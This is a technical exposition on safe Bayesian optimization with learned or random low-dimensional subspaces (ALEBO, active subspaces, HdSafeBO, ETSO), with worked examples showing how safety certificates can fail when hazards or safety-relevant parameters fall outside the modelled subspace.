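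*Re-Examining Linear Embeddings for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Letham, Calandra and colleagues, 2020) studied these modelling problems and introduced an improved method, ALEBO. It showed that when the subspace has more than two dimensions, nearly all points in REMBO's search region fall outside the box, so REMBO mostly tests clipped settings. Clipping bends the slice along the faces of the box, which lie at different angles to the directions that matter. The function therefore changes at a different rate on each face, and a kernel with the same length-scale everywhere can't represent it well.

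ALEBO makes three changes. It replaces the ordinary kernel on y with a Mahalanobis kernel,

exp( −(y − y′)ᵀΓ(y − y′) ),

where the matrix Γ sets how quickly the function can change in each direction on the slice. It searches only those y whose settings lie inside the box, a region with flat sides called a polytope, so it never clips. And it uses a subspace with more dimensions than f's effective dimension, to raise the chance that the polytope contains an optimum.

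The new Mahalanobis kernel greatly improved predictions. Letham and colleagues took a function of six parameters, added 94 irrelevant ones and drew a random six-dimensional subspace. They then fitted a model with each kernel to 100 points that needed no clipping. The model with the standard kernel predicted the average everywhere, while the one with the Mahalanobis kernel accurately predicted 50 new points.

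A safety certificate needs the correct kernel, but ALEBO estimates the kernel's Γ from the test results because the directions that matter are unknown. For a 12-dimensional subspace, this means estimating 78 numbers. The safety theorem doesn't cover a kernel chosen from the same data, and results from near the seed could make g look constant in a direction where it drops sharply farther away. A safe search should instead use the Γ that follows from the kernel assumed for all D parameters, which is AᵀA/(2ℓ²) in the example above. This Γ gives wider intervals because it doesn't account for a low effective dimension, but the original norm bound remains valid.

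The polytope is necessary if the model uses a Mahalanobis kernel, because the function on the slice usually has a kink where clipping begins, and the RKHS of this kernel contains only smooth functions. An engineer who prefers clipping can compute the kernel from the clipped settings, as in REMBO's D-dimensional option. The norm rule covers this case because it holds for any map from y to settings. Clipping lets a search that starts near the edge of the box continue along its faces.

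The third change affects only how good a setting the search can find. For a problem with 100 parameters and an effective dimension of 6, Letham and colleagues estimated the chance that the polytope contains an optimum, assuming that the optimum is equally likely to be anywhere along the parameters that matter. The chance was close to zero with a six-dimensional subspace, about 50% with 12 dimensions and nearly 100% with 20. These figures are for subspaces through the centre of the box, so a search starting from a seed near the edge would probably need more dimensions.

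Adding dimensions brings back the problem that the slice was meant to avoid. In 20 dimensions, each test certifies only a tiny share of the slice, and a grid with 20 values per dimension would have about 10²⁶ settings. ALEBO can work in 20 dimensions because it may test any setting on the slice, however far from the seed, while a safe search has to expand outwards in small certified steps.

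## How is a subspace learned from data, and does it keep what matters for safety?

A random subspace needs extra dimensions because many of its directions may barely affect the machine. Test results, old records or a simulator can help find better directions. Most methods look for the directions along which a function varies most on average. This works well for finding good settings but is less reliable for safety, because a rare hazard can have little effect on the average and the data often describe the objective f instead of the safety function g.

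### The directions of steepest average change

Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, start from the gradient ∇g(x), which lists the slopes of g at x along all D parameters. They average the products of these slopes over the range of settings:

C = E[ ∇g(x) ∇g(x)ᵀ ].

The average E can weight all settings equally or favour some of them. C is a D × D matrix whose eigenvectors w₁, …, w_D are perpendicular directions in parameter space. Each eigenvalue λᵢ is the average squared slope of g along wᵢ. The engineer keeps the d directions with the largest eigenvalues and treats the others as inactive. The kept directions span the active subspace.

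For example, the function exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂) depends on both parameters, so removing either one would lose information. But its matrix C has only one positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector points along (0.7, 0.3), and a single gradient is enough to find that direction.

The reduced model predicts g(x) by F(x), the average of g over all settings that agree with x along the kept directions. Constantine and colleagues prove that

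E[ (g − F)² ] ≤ c · (λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D),

where c depends on the range and weighting of the settings but not on g. If the discarded eigenvalues are all zero, g is constant along the inactive directions and the reduced model is exact. Otherwise, the bound limits only the average squared error, so the error can still be large at a few settings.

Errors in the estimated directions add to this. If the matrix of estimated eigenvectors differs from the true one by at most a, the bound becomes

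c · ( a·√(λ₁ + … + λ_d) + √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) )².

If the kept eigenvalues sum to 1, the discarded ones sum to 0.01, and a = 0.1, the bound is four times as high as with the exact directions.

### A narrow hazard barely changes the average

Suppose a hazard lowers g by h at the centre of a ball of radius w, and by less towards the edge. Slopes inside the ball are about h/w, and the ball's share of the parameter space is proportional to w^D. Multiplying the squared slopes by this share shows that the hazard adds an amount proportional to h²w^(D−2) to the eigenvalues. With three or more parameters, a narrower hazard of the same depth adds less, because its volume shrinks faster than its squared slopes grow.

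Take a unit cube with equal weights and a cone-shaped hazard with h = 2 and w = 0.25:

| Parameters D | Share of the cube inside the hazard | Amount added to the sum of the eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 12.6 |
| 3 | 6.5% | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.00024% | 0.00016 |

Now let g be 1 − 0.5x₁ minus this hazard, placed at the centre of a ten-parameter cube. The first eigenvalue is 0.25, because of the slope along x₁, and the other nine are about 0.000016 each. Choosing a subspace from these eigenvalues would mean keeping x₁ and discarding the rest. The theorem then limits the root-mean-square error to about 0.004, and the actual error is ten times smaller. Yet the model predicts g = 0.75 at the centre of the hazard, where the true value is −1.25.

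Constantine and colleagues estimate the matrix C from gradients at randomly drawn settings. They warn that these samples may not reveal the true directions if the function varies only in a small part of the range. In the ten-parameter example, about one random setting in 410,000 falls inside the hazard. Drawing more samples would not help, because even the exact C gives the hazard almost no weight.

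A hazard can also disappear without being narrow. Many related methods keep enough directions to reach a certain share of the sum of the eigenvalues, while Constantine and colleagues mostly let the affordable size of the model decide. Neither rule considers how close g is to zero. Let x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, with the seed at (0,0), and let

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.5 + 4x₁² − 0.7x₂.

The eigenvalues are 21.3 for x₁ and 0.49 for x₂, so x₁ accounts for 98% of their sum. But changing x₁ only makes the machine safer, while raising x₂ to 1 lowers g from 0.5 to −0.2. A model that discards x₂ can't distinguish (0,1) from the seed, so it certifies (0,1) as safe.

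### Directions that matter for f but not for g

Suppose two motors lift the ends of a beam at speeds x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. The engineer wants the beam to rise quickly without tilting too far, so

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ and g(x) = 0.5 − (x₁ − x₂)².

The matrix for f has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and its active direction is (1, 1), an equal change in both speeds. The matrix for g has eigenvalues 4/3 and 0, and its active direction is (1, −1). An analysis of f discards this second direction, which is the only one that matters for safety.

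If the engineer restricts the search to equal speeds, every test gives g = 0.5, and the search can reach the fastest setting, (1,1). If she restricts the model instead, by assuming that g also depends only on x₁ + x₂, the same tests lead her to certify (1,0) as safe, although g is −0.5 there.

She could avoid this by computing a separate matrix for each function and keeping the leading directions of every matrix. Adding the matrices instead is risky because the result depends on units. If she recorded f in millimetres instead of metres, the eigenvalues of its matrix would grow by a factor of a million, and g would have little influence on the sum. Keeping every function's directions also removes fewer dimensions. On the proton accelerator, which has 224 monitored signals, there might be few directions left to discard.

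Another option is to fit the subspace to safety itself. *Learning a Low-dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this for the state of a quadcopter, given by 12 numbers for its position, orientation and velocities. Each starting state is labeled safe if the controller can bring a simulated quadcopter back to a hover without crashing. Because the flights are simulated, the labeled data can include many crashes without damaging a real quadcopter.

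### Estimating the directions from tests

Constantine and colleagues designed their method for computer models that can calculate gradients. On a physical machine, an engineer has to estimate gradients from the differences between test results. One gradient for ten parameters takes 11 tests. Without prior knowledge of C, the engineer needs at least ten gradients, at settings spread over the whole range, so at least 110 tests. Most of these tests would be far outside the region that a safe algorithm can certify from its seed.

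*High-Dimensional Gaussian Process Bandits* (Djolonga, Krause and Cevher, 2013) presents SI-BO, an algorithm that uses the low effective dimension to keep the number of tests manageable. SI-BO draws random centres on a sphere and takes small steps from each one in random directions. If f varies along only a few directions, all its gradients lie in the subspace spanned by those directions, so a matrix with one gradient per column has low rank. SI-BO reconstructs this matrix from the measured changes in f, extracts the subspace and runs ordinary Bayesian optimization within it. On functions that varied along two directions hidden among 100 parameters, it eventually beat both a search in a random subspace and a search over all 100 parameters, in runs of about 3,500 tests.

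SI-BO does not check whether any of these tests are safe. Its centres also lie close to the outer edge of the search range, about as far as possible from a seed in the middle.

Djolonga and colleagues prove a bound on the largest error anywhere, which is more useful for safety than a bound on the average error. If the function varies along exactly the assumed number of directions, the largest error is at most a constant times the sine of the angle between the true and the estimated subspace. For a single direction and slopes and curvatures of at most 1, the constant is about 1.4. An angle of 10 degrees then allows an error of up to about 0.25, and guaranteeing an error below 0.05 requires an angle of at most 2 degrees. An engineer could subtract this maximum error from every lower bound. But the result requires the other directions to have no effect, and Binois and Wycoff observe that in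 practice most parameters have at least a small effect.

Wycoff, Binois and Wild (2020), in *Sequential Learning of Active Subspaces*, don't need gradient measurements. They fit a Gaussian process to the test results in all D dimensions and calculate the expected C directly from it:

Cᵢⱼ = Eᵢⱼ − tr(K⁻¹Wᵢⱼ) + yᵀK⁻¹WᵢⱼK⁻¹y.

Here y is the vector of results, K is the kernel matrix including noise, and Eᵢⱼ and Wᵢⱼ are averages of the kernel's derivatives over the range of settings. The first two terms represent the remaining uncertainty about the slopes, and the third comes from the slopes of the predicted mean.

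The uncertainty terms offer some protection. With a squared-exponential kernel of variance 1 and length-scale 0.5, every direction has an eigenvalue of 4 before the first test. Flat results near the seed reduce this value only slightly, because slopes elsewhere remain uncertain. But the engineer loses this protection by refitting the length-scales to the same results, because a parameter that looks flat near the seed may then get a length-scale of 5, which lowers its initial eigenvalue to 0.04.

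Because the formula works with results from any settings, an engineer can apply it to the records of a safe search. Wycoff and colleagues also propose rules for testing next the setting whose result could change C the most. These rules have no safety constraint. An engineer could restrict them to the certified safe set, but would then learn mainly about slopes in that region.

Those slopes can rank the parameters wrongly. Let x₁ and x₂ be changes from the seed between −1 and 1, and let g = 1 − 0.3x₁ − 2x₂⁴. If all tests stay within 0.3 of the seed in each parameter, the average squared slope is 0.09 along x₁ and 0.007 along x₂, so x₁ looks 13 times as important. Over the whole range, the average squared slope along x₂ is 9.1, about 100 times that along x₁. Tests near the seed can therefore miss the direction that leads to accidents, but random tests across the whole range can cause the accidents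 that the method should prevent.

Some methods instead rank parameters by their fitted length-scales, assuming that a short length-scale means a strong influence. Wycoff and colleagues give a counterexample, 0.1·sin(20x₁) − 4x₂² on the unit square. The parameter x₁ adds only a fast ripple of amplitude 0.1, while x₂ changes the function by 4, yet the fitted length-scale is much shorter for x₁. The matrix C ranks the two correctly, with an eigenvalue about ten times as large for x₂. However, C can also fail, because it measures slopes rather than total changes. If the ripple were five times as fast, C would rank x₁ first.

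In one experiment, *NeST-BO* (2025) fits a model once at the start, selects the parameters with short length-scales and holds all others at their values in the best setting so far. Selecting parameters this way would do less harm in a safe search because it restricts the search, so a wrong selection would mainly reduce performance.

### Directions from past settings and simulators

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points is most spread out. Applying it to past settings requires no new tests and so poses no risk. But PCA uses no measurements of f or g, so its directions reflect only how people have operated the machine. If the beam's operators have always changed both motor speeds together, PCA keeps the sum of the speeds and discards their difference, which alone determines whether the beam is safe.

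Fröhlich, Klenske and colleagues (2020) apply PCA to gains calculated from models of the machine, in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search in High-Dimensional Systems via Automatic Domain Selection*. They record how the machine responds to control inputs, fit a range of plausible linear models to the data, and calculate the optimal gains for each model. PCA then finds the directions along which these gains differ most. Bayesian optimization searches widely along these directions and hardly at all along the others. If the best setting lies on the boundary of the search range, the range grows in that direction.

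In a simulation, the method tuned all 48 gains of a quadcopter controller. Within 30 trials, it consistently beat a standard controller designed from the true dynamics, while a search in random subspaces of 10 and 20 dimensions did not.

A small spread along a direction means that the best gains vary little in that direction across the plausible models. Other gains may still be unsafe, and the spread may even be small because the machine is very sensitive to changes in that direction. The result is therefore a reasonable basis for restricting the search, but not for restricting the model of g.

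The sampling had no safety guarantee either. To collect data from a real pendulum, Fröhlich and colleagues applied random inputs until it tipped by more than 30 degrees, and repeated this five times. That is harmless for a small pendulum but not for a large drone. During the search that followed, most but not all of the tested gains kept the pendulum stable.

The riskiest part of the search can be done in a simulator. Muni's *Opening the Black Box* describes SafeOpt-HD, which also tunes a quadrotor controller with 48 parameters. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, first looks for regions likely to contain good settings, using a simulator that takes little compute but may be inaccurate. SafeOpt or another safe method then searches only those regions. An inaccurate simulator can lead the search to the wrong regions, but the safe method still has to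 certify each test. It also needs a safe seed within the selected regions, and a setting that flies well in a poor simulator may not be safe on the real drone.

*SafeAPT* (2022) also prepares a set of robot policies in simulation. In the real trials, it excludes policies using a lower-bound safety rule like SafeOpt's and chooses among the rest by expected improvement.

Some recent work on ordinary optimization also searches outside the learned directions. In *SABLE*, Bodin, Kreusser and colleagues (2026) optimize designs with thousands of parameters, using fewer tests than parameters. They found that one common rule for choosing tests can explore too little outside the directions spanned by the data, so they use a schedule to set the size of moves outside those directions. In a safe search, these moves would be the hardest to certify, because the data contain the least information about g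 there.

### HdSafeBO: searching a compressed space

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) combine a learned subspace with a safety rule. They have used their algorithm, HdSafeBO, on a simulated hand with thousands of control parameters and on a patient with an implanted electrode array.

HdSafeBO needs an encoder, which compresses a setting into a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns such a list back into a full setting. Both can come from PCA or from an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct data. In each round, HdSafeBO encodes all tested settings and fits Gaussian processes for f and g in the compressed space. It then limits the search to a cube around the best safe setting so far and removes points that fail its safety rule. It draws a random function from the model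 of f and picks the remaining point where that function is highest. The decoder converts this point into a setting for the next test.

The cube's sides double after a set number of successful tests in a row and halve after a set number of failed tests in a row. A test succeeds if it is safe and improves on the best setting so far; otherwise, it fails. If the cube reaches its minimum size, the algorithm resets it to its initial size and keeps all the data.

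### Does the map carry safety back?

Wei and colleagues argue that certificates from the compressed space remain valid for the full settings if the encoder preserves distances. Many kernels, including the squared-exponential, depend only on the distance between two settings, so the confidence intervals are the same in both spaces when the distances match.

This reasoning is correct, but no encoder can preserve the distances between all settings. Three points that are all 1 apart fit in a plane but not on a line. Similarly, D + 1 points at equal distances from one another need D dimensions. A linear encoder also maps at least one direction to zero, so two settings that differ only along that direction get the same code, however far apart they are.

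PCA's decoder preserves the distances between compressed points because its directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If all tests lay on the PCA subspace, the compressed model would match the full one, as with the slices in the previous section.

The problem arises with tests off the subspace, such as those collected before the search. The encoder records each one at its projection, the nearest setting on the subspace. Suppose a noise-free test gave g = 1 at a setting 0.5 away from the subspace. The compressed model treats the projection as if it had been tested, with a value of 1 and no uncertainty. With the kernel and β of the earlier examples, the full model gives the projection a lower bound of −0.98, so the projection could be unsafe.

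Recording results in this way assumes that g doesn't change between a setting and its projection. HdSafeBO therefore restricts the model as well as the search. As with REMBO, an engineer can remove this assumption by computing the kernel from the full settings in D dimensions, but this widens the intervals.

Wei and colleagues write that PCA qualifies as distance-preserving if it keeps more components than the problem's effective dimension. But those components may not include the directions that affect g. Suppose the beam has a third parameter that operators often vary but that doesn't affect g. PCA then keeps two components, the sum of the speeds and the third parameter. This is more than g's effective dimension of 1, but neither component includes the difference in speeds, which g depends on.

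For the electrode array, Wei and colleagues used an autoencoder trained with a penalty for distorting distances. On 10,000 sample settings, the correlation between original and compressed distances was 0.97, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary autoencoder. The match is good overall, but a certificate can depend on a single pair of settings whose distance is badly wrong. They acknowledge that an imperfect map could lead to unsafe tests, and recommend checking before the search how well the map preserves distances.

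### A guarantee for each test

Where SafeOpt relies on the lower confidence bound for g, HdSafeBO uses the upper bound by default. It considers a setting for testing if

μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ 0.

With β = 2, this excludes only settings that are almost certainly unsafe under the model. Wei and colleagues argue that lower bounds are too cautious for the search to progress with so many parameters. They add that prior knowledge often narrows the search to a range where a fair share of settings are safe anyway.

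Their guarantee assumes that g is a random draw from the Gaussian process in the model. Given the data, g(x) then follows a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). A setting that just passes the rule is safe with probability 1 − Φ(β), where Φ(β) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below β. To guarantee a probability of at least α for each test, β must be no higher than the value in this table:

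| Required probability α that a test is safe | Largest allowed β |
|---|---|
| 2.3% | 2 |
| 16% | 1 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | −1.28 |
| 99% | −2.33 |

The optimistic rule needs a positive β, so it applies only if the required probability of safety, α, is below 50%. Wei and colleagues point out that for a higher α, β is negative and the rule becomes a lower bound. In all their main experiments, though, they set β to 2, which guarantees only that each test has at least a 2.3% chance of being safe.

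A guarantee that each test is probably safe is also much weaker than SafeOpt's guarantee for a whole run. If each of 441 tests had a 99% chance of being safe, independently of the others, there would be only about a 1% chance that all of them were safe. Under the same assumption, a 99% chance that the whole run is safe would require β to be about −4.1.

Wei and colleagues also bound the expected sum of all safety violations, where each violation is how far g falls below zero in an unsafe test. The bound contains the factor 1 − α, which is 0.977 for β = 2, so the safety rule lowers the bound by only about 2%.

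### Results in simulation and with a patient

In the first experiment, Wei and colleagues drew f and g at random from Gaussian processes, with 1,000 parameters and an effective dimension of 40. PCA reduced the parameters to 50 dimensions. Each of the 100 runs had 500 tests, including 200 initial ones. HdSafeBO reached an average objective of 3.96, and LineBO came second with 3.07. SafeOpt could not expand beyond its initial settings.

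In HdSafeBO's runs, 81% of tests were safe, compared with 77% to 78% for the other methods. A test counted as safe if a random function with mean 0 and variance 1 was at least −0.75, and 77% of randomly chosen settings meet this threshold. The other methods were therefore about as safe as random testing, and HdSafeBO was slightly safer, with a standard error of two percentage points. Its total violation was clearly lower, at 27.4 compared with at least 36.6 for the other methods.

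The second experiment used a simulated hand with 55 muscles, which had to turn a bottle upright and hold it. The controller computed each muscle's activation from 65 measurements, so it had 55 × 65 = 3,575 parameters. To reduce this number, Wei and colleagues trained another controller by reinforcement learning and recorded its muscle activity over 1,000 attempts. PCA found five patterns of muscles that tend to act together, which left 5 × 65 = 325 parameters. The hand could drop the bottle any number of times during training, so on a real robot this step would have to be safe too.

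No method other than HdSafeBO improved the objective with all 3,575 parameters. Several others did with the reduced set, but they learned more slowly than HdSafeBO and had more unsafe tests. A test was unsafe if a dropped bottle landed faster than the average speed under random control.

Wei and colleagues also varied β from 0 to 16 and found similar results, with safety perhaps slightly worse at higher values. At β = 16, the rule excludes almost nothing and the guaranteed probability is near zero, so most of the safety in this task must have come from something other than the width of the confidence intervals. The local search is a likely source, since it keeps tests close to a setting already known to be safe. Results became less safe without it. Removing the safety rule led to more unsafe tests early in the search.

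The clinical trial involved a paraplegic patient with an electrode array implanted at the spinal cord. A setting specifies the role of each of 16 contacts and the strength of the current. Wei and colleagues converted each setting into an image of the electric field and compressed the image to 16 numbers with the autoencoder. They aimed to activate one muscle group without activating others. The patient and the therapists rated the safety of each trial.

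After 132 initial trials with typical therapy settings, the team ran another 504 over a month. HdSafeBO chose 441 of these and the therapist chose the rest. Selectivity improved for seven of the eight target muscles. Three of HdSafeBO's settings (0.7%) were rated unsafe. They caused large leg movements but no pain or injury.

This is a far better record than the 2.3% guarantee would suggest, but we can't tell from the trial how much of it is due to the algorithm. The team had limited the number of positive and negative contacts to combinations consistent with clinical experience, and therapists supervised every trial. The team also didn't compare the algorithm with another method or with random settings from the same restricted range. Wei and colleagues caution that the optimistic rule may lead to more unsafe tests on a completely unexplored problem.

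## What if the unsafe region lies outside the modelled subspace?

A subspace chosen for its effect on the objective can leave out a parameter that matters only for safety. The risk of an accident then depends on whether that parameter changes and what changes it.

Take a motor that drives a pump and has a fan to cool it. Let x₁ and x₂ be the increases in the motor's acceleration and top speed from their seed values, each between 0 and 1. Let x₃ be the reduction in fan speed, so a negative value means a faster fan. The engineer wants to pump as much as possible without overheating the motor:

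f(x) = x₁ + x₂ and g(x) = 1 − 0.6x₁ − 0.6x₂ − x₃.

The fan has no effect on f, so an analysis of f would discard x₃. Suppose the engineer then models g as a function of x₁ and x₂ alone. If tests are noise-free, the lower bound at a tested setting equals the measured value. The table compares this bound with the true safety margin in five situations:

| What happens to the fan | Setting in use | Lower bound | True g |
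|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at its seed speed | (0.8, 0.8, 0) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| It slows in step with x₁ and x₂ | (0.4, 0.4, 0.32) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| It ran faster in the old tests than it does now | (1, 1, 0) | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Dust clogs its filter during the search | (0.8, 0.8, 0.3) | 0.04 | −0.26 |
| An operator slows it after the search | (0.8, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.04 | −0.06 |

### When every test stays on the subspace

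If the fan speed stays fixed, the search stays on a slice through the seed, so the usual guarantee applies and no test runs the motor with a slow fan. Only performance can suffer. At the seed fan speed, a setting is safe as long as x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.67. Speeding up the fan by 0.2 would make (1, 1) safe and allow f to reach 2, but a search that never changes the fan speed can't find this improvement.

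The search may also change the fan speed. Most random lines in LineBO, for example, change every parameter at once. Suppose the search moves on a slanted plane where x₃ = 0.4(x₁ + x₂). There, g equals 1 − x₁ − x₂, so a model fitted to tests on this plane learns the combined effect of the motor settings and the fan. Its certificates hold under the usual conditions, but only for settings on the plane. The bound of 0.20 at (0.4, 0.4) applies with the fan slowed by 0.32, but with the same motor settings and the fan slowed by 0.6, the true value of g is −0.08.

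As on any slice, the kernel has to measure distances in all the parameters. If the kernel from the earlier examples left out x₃, the seed would certify equal increases in x₁ and x₂ of up to 0.167 on this plane, instead of 0.145.

### When old tests had a different fan speed

Suppose an earlier test at (1, 1), with the fan running 0.6 above its seed speed, gave g = 0.4. A model without x₃ records this result at (1, 1), much as HdSafeBO records earlier tests at their projections. If the search now runs the fan at its seed speed, the model certifies (1, 1) with a lower bound of 0.4, although the true value is −0.2.

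Records with several fan speeds can expose the error. For example, another old test at (1, 1), with the fan running faster by only 0.4, would have given g = 0.2. The model treats the two tests as measurements of the same setting. If the noise standard deviation is 0.05, the difference between two such measurements has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A difference of 0.2 is nearly three times that, which gives an engineer who checks for such disagreements reason to suspect a missing parameter. Fitting the noise level to the data instead would hide the problem, because the model would treat the disagreement as noise and predict about 0.3. If all the old tests had used the same fan speed, they would not show this disagreement.

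### When something else moves the parameter

Wear, temperature or an operator can change a parameter that the search holds constant. In the pump example, dust in the filter has the same effect as slowing the fan by 0.3. At the seed, the safety margin would still be 0.7. But pumping more means running hotter, so the best settings lie close to the safety limit, and tuning towards them uses up most of the margin that would have absorbed the change.

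In *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023) deliberately created such a change. They tuned four gains of a small drone's position controller but not the gains of its attitude controller, which controls its tilt. Later they multiplied all the attitude gains by a constant, which has the same effect as changing the drone's moment of inertia.

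In simulation, with a factor of 0.65, a SafeOpt search that was still running crashed the drone in all 50 runs. The drone never crashed when SafeOpt had stopped after 15 rounds and kept its best controller. This is probably because a running search keeps testing uncertain settings, often near the edge of a certified set that is now out of date. On the real drone, with a factor of 0.40, both versions crashed in two of ten runs.

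Holzapfel and colleagues' algorithm, ETSO, compares each result with the model's prediction. If the gap exceeds a threshold, ETSO deletes the old data, returns to a backup controller and starts a new search. ETSO had no crashes in simulation or on the real drone, but the drone comparison showed a difference of only two crashes in ten runs, which could be due to chance.

ETSO's safety argument assumes that the backup controller is safe under all conditions and that every relevant change is large enough to detect. During a search, the detection threshold is high because the results of the tested settings are uncertain, so some changes may go unnoticed. The drone must also survive the first flight after a change, since ETSO detects the change only from that flight's result. In the pump example, if the filter clogs between two tests, the motor has already overheated when the engineer sees a surprising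 result.

If the engineer can measure the changing parameter, the model can include it as a context, a variable that affects f and g but the optimizer doesn't choose. Berkenkamp and colleagues give a robot's battery level and the weather as examples. They multiply the kernel for the settings by a kernel for the context, so a result counts for less as conditions change. With a length-scale of 0.5 for the context, β = 2 and a noise-free result of g = 1, a test certifies its own setting until the context has changed by more than 0.24. Stenger and colleagues describe safe searches that compute the certified set only for the current context. After a large change this set may be empty, and the engineer then needs a seed that is safe under the new conditions.

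When nobody can measure the change, the model can use time instead. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) includes time in the kernel. *An optimization method to compensate accelerator performance drifts* (2022) weights each measurement by its age when estimating the probability of safety. Particle accelerators need such methods because their parameters drift, which Kirschner and colleagues give as one reason operators must keep retuning free electron lasers. According to Stenger and colleagues, modelling time can work better than resets if engineers know how the machine changes, but this knowledge is often missing or unreliable.

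### When someone retunes the parameter afterwards

The same gap can appear after the search ends. Suppose the search recommends (0.8, 0.8), and an operator then slows the fan by 0.1 to save electricity. The model predicts no effect on safety, but g falls from 0.04 to −0.06.

This error is easier to prevent than wear. The search certified a full setting that includes the fan speed, so the engineer can record all three values and lock them together. Changing the fan speed later creates a new setting that needs its own certificate.

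### A safety margin for distance

A simple rule can protect against changes in the ignored parameters. For a setting x, let p be the nearest point on the modelled subspace and r the distance between them. In the pump example, p = (x₁, x₂, 0) and r is the size of x₃. Suppose that moving along the inactive directions lowers g by at most L per unit of distance. Then

g(x) ≥ g(p) − L·r ≥ l(p) − L·r,

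where l(p) is the model's lower bound at p. The setting x is therefore safe if

l(p) ≥ L·r.

SafeOpt's original Lipschitz rule has the same form, but here L only has to hold along the inactive directions. Fiedler and colleagues note that a known curve can replace the straight line L·r, as long as the curve increases with distance and g never falls by more than the curve's value at that distance.

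The fan example has L = 1. At (0.5, 0.5) the lower bound is 0.4, so the motor stays safe if the fan slows by up to 0.4. At (0.8, 0.8) the limit is 0.04. An engineer who expects dust to have an effect of up to 0.3 should accept only settings with a lower bound of at least 0.3. This limits x₁ + x₂ to 1.17 instead of 1.67, which reduces the possible gain in f by 30%.

The rule works only if l(p) is valid, which it isn't when the data include tests at other fan speeds. The model's prediction at p is a weighted sum of test results, with weights wᵢ. If g changes by at most L per unit in either direction, its value at a test point a distance rᵢ from the subspace can differ from its value at that point's projection by up to L·rᵢ. The engineer can allow for this by subtracting L·Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ from the lower bound. For the old test at (1, 1) with the faster fan, the weight is 1 and the distance is 0.6, so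 the bound drops from 0.4 to −0.2, which removes the false certificate.

### How the margin grows with the number of ignored parameters

If m ignored parameters each shift by δ, the distance r is δ√m. When δ is 0.1, r is 0.1 for one parameter, 0.5 for 25 and 1 for 100. With L = 1, a setting would need a lower bound of at least 1 to stay certified when 100 ignored parameters each shift by 0.1. In the pump example, only the seed's own motor settings have a lower bound that high.

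L can also grow. If each parameter alone can lower g by s per unit, all m together can lower it by s√m per unit of distance, and the required margin becomes s·δ·m. A hundred parameters that each lower g by only 0.01 can together lower it by 1.

Using a separate rate limit for each parameter can reduce the margin. If parameter i can lower g by at most Lᵢ per unit and changes by Δᵢ between p and x, a margin of Σ Lᵢ|Δᵢ| is enough, because we can get from p to x by changing one parameter at a time. Suppose one of 100 parameters has a limit of 1 and the others have no effect. If every parameter changes by 0.1, the sum is 0.1, whereas L·r is 1.

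These margins cover the worst combination of shifts. If the 100 small effects of 0.01 had random, independent signs, their total would typically be about 0.1 instead of 1. But heat or wear can push many parameters in the same direction, and that direction may be the harmful one.

### Where could the slope limit come from?

An engineer may know the slope limit L from physics or a data sheet, for instance from how much heat the fan removes at each speed. Fiedler and colleagues argue that L is easier for engineers to interpret and relate to what they know about a machine than an RKHS norm is. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that estimating L is about as difficult as estimating the norm.

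A norm bound B also implies a slope limit. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, gives a short proof that

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ B · √( k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) ).

For a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale ℓ, the square root is at most the distance divided by ℓ, so L = B/ℓ. With B = 2 and ℓ = 0.5, L is 4, so a shift of only 0.1 would require a margin of 0.4.

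The kernel in this formula must include the ignored parameters. A kernel without x₃ treats two settings that differ only in fan speed as identical. The square root is then zero, so the formula gives L = 0 however much the fan matters.

The limit is also only as reliable as the norm bound B. When Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt on a function whose norm was 10, no run included an unsafe test with the correct bound, but 1,338 of 10,000 runs did when the bound was set to 2.5.

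Test results alone can't provide the Lipschitz constant L. Keslin (2026) points out in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that L is a maximum over the whole space, so nobody can estimate an upper bound for it without sampling every setting. Data provide only a lower confidence bound, but safety requires an upper bound. Estimation also gets harder as the number of dimensions grows, according to *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017). A method that reduces hundreds of parameters to a few ignores most of them.

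Even a correct L can be too large to be practical. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that a single pair of points can make the constant arbitrarily large, even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. An engineer can partly avoid this problem by using a limit that holds only in the region where the machine will operate, provided that region includes the straight path from p to x.

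### "We only ignore harmless parameters"

Engineers may reply that they leave out only parameters they know to be harmless. This reply is convincing if their knowledge comes from how the machine works. For example, a parameter that only sets how often the controller writes to a log file is unlikely to overheat the motor.

The reply is much weaker if "harmless" means that the parameter has no visible effect on performance. In a free electron laser, for example, two magnets can push the beam to one side and back, which may leave the pulse energy unchanged but bring the beam closer to the pipe wall between them.

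A test near the seed can also be misleading. Suppose the fan matters only when the motor works hard, so that the last term of g is x₃(x₁ + x₂)/1.6 instead of x₃. Slowing the fan then has no effect at the seed, but it has the same effect as before at (0.8, 0.8), where a clogged filter still lowers g to −0.26.

A useful test would therefore measure g instead of f, at settings where the motor works hard, and over the whole range through which the fan's effect may later change. It can begin where the margin is large. At (0.5, 0.5), slowing the fan by 0.3 lowers g from 0.40 to 0.21. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, four tests at each fan speed would show this drop at more than five standard deviations. The model's certificate doesn't cover a slower fan, so the engineer should slow it in small steps and check g after each one.

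Showing that the fan has no effect takes more tests. At (0.8, 0.8), where the margin is 0.04, the engineer has to rule out a drop larger than that. If the fan had no effect, 13 tests at each speed would reduce the standard deviation of the measured difference to 0.02, just enough to rule out such a drop at two standard deviations.

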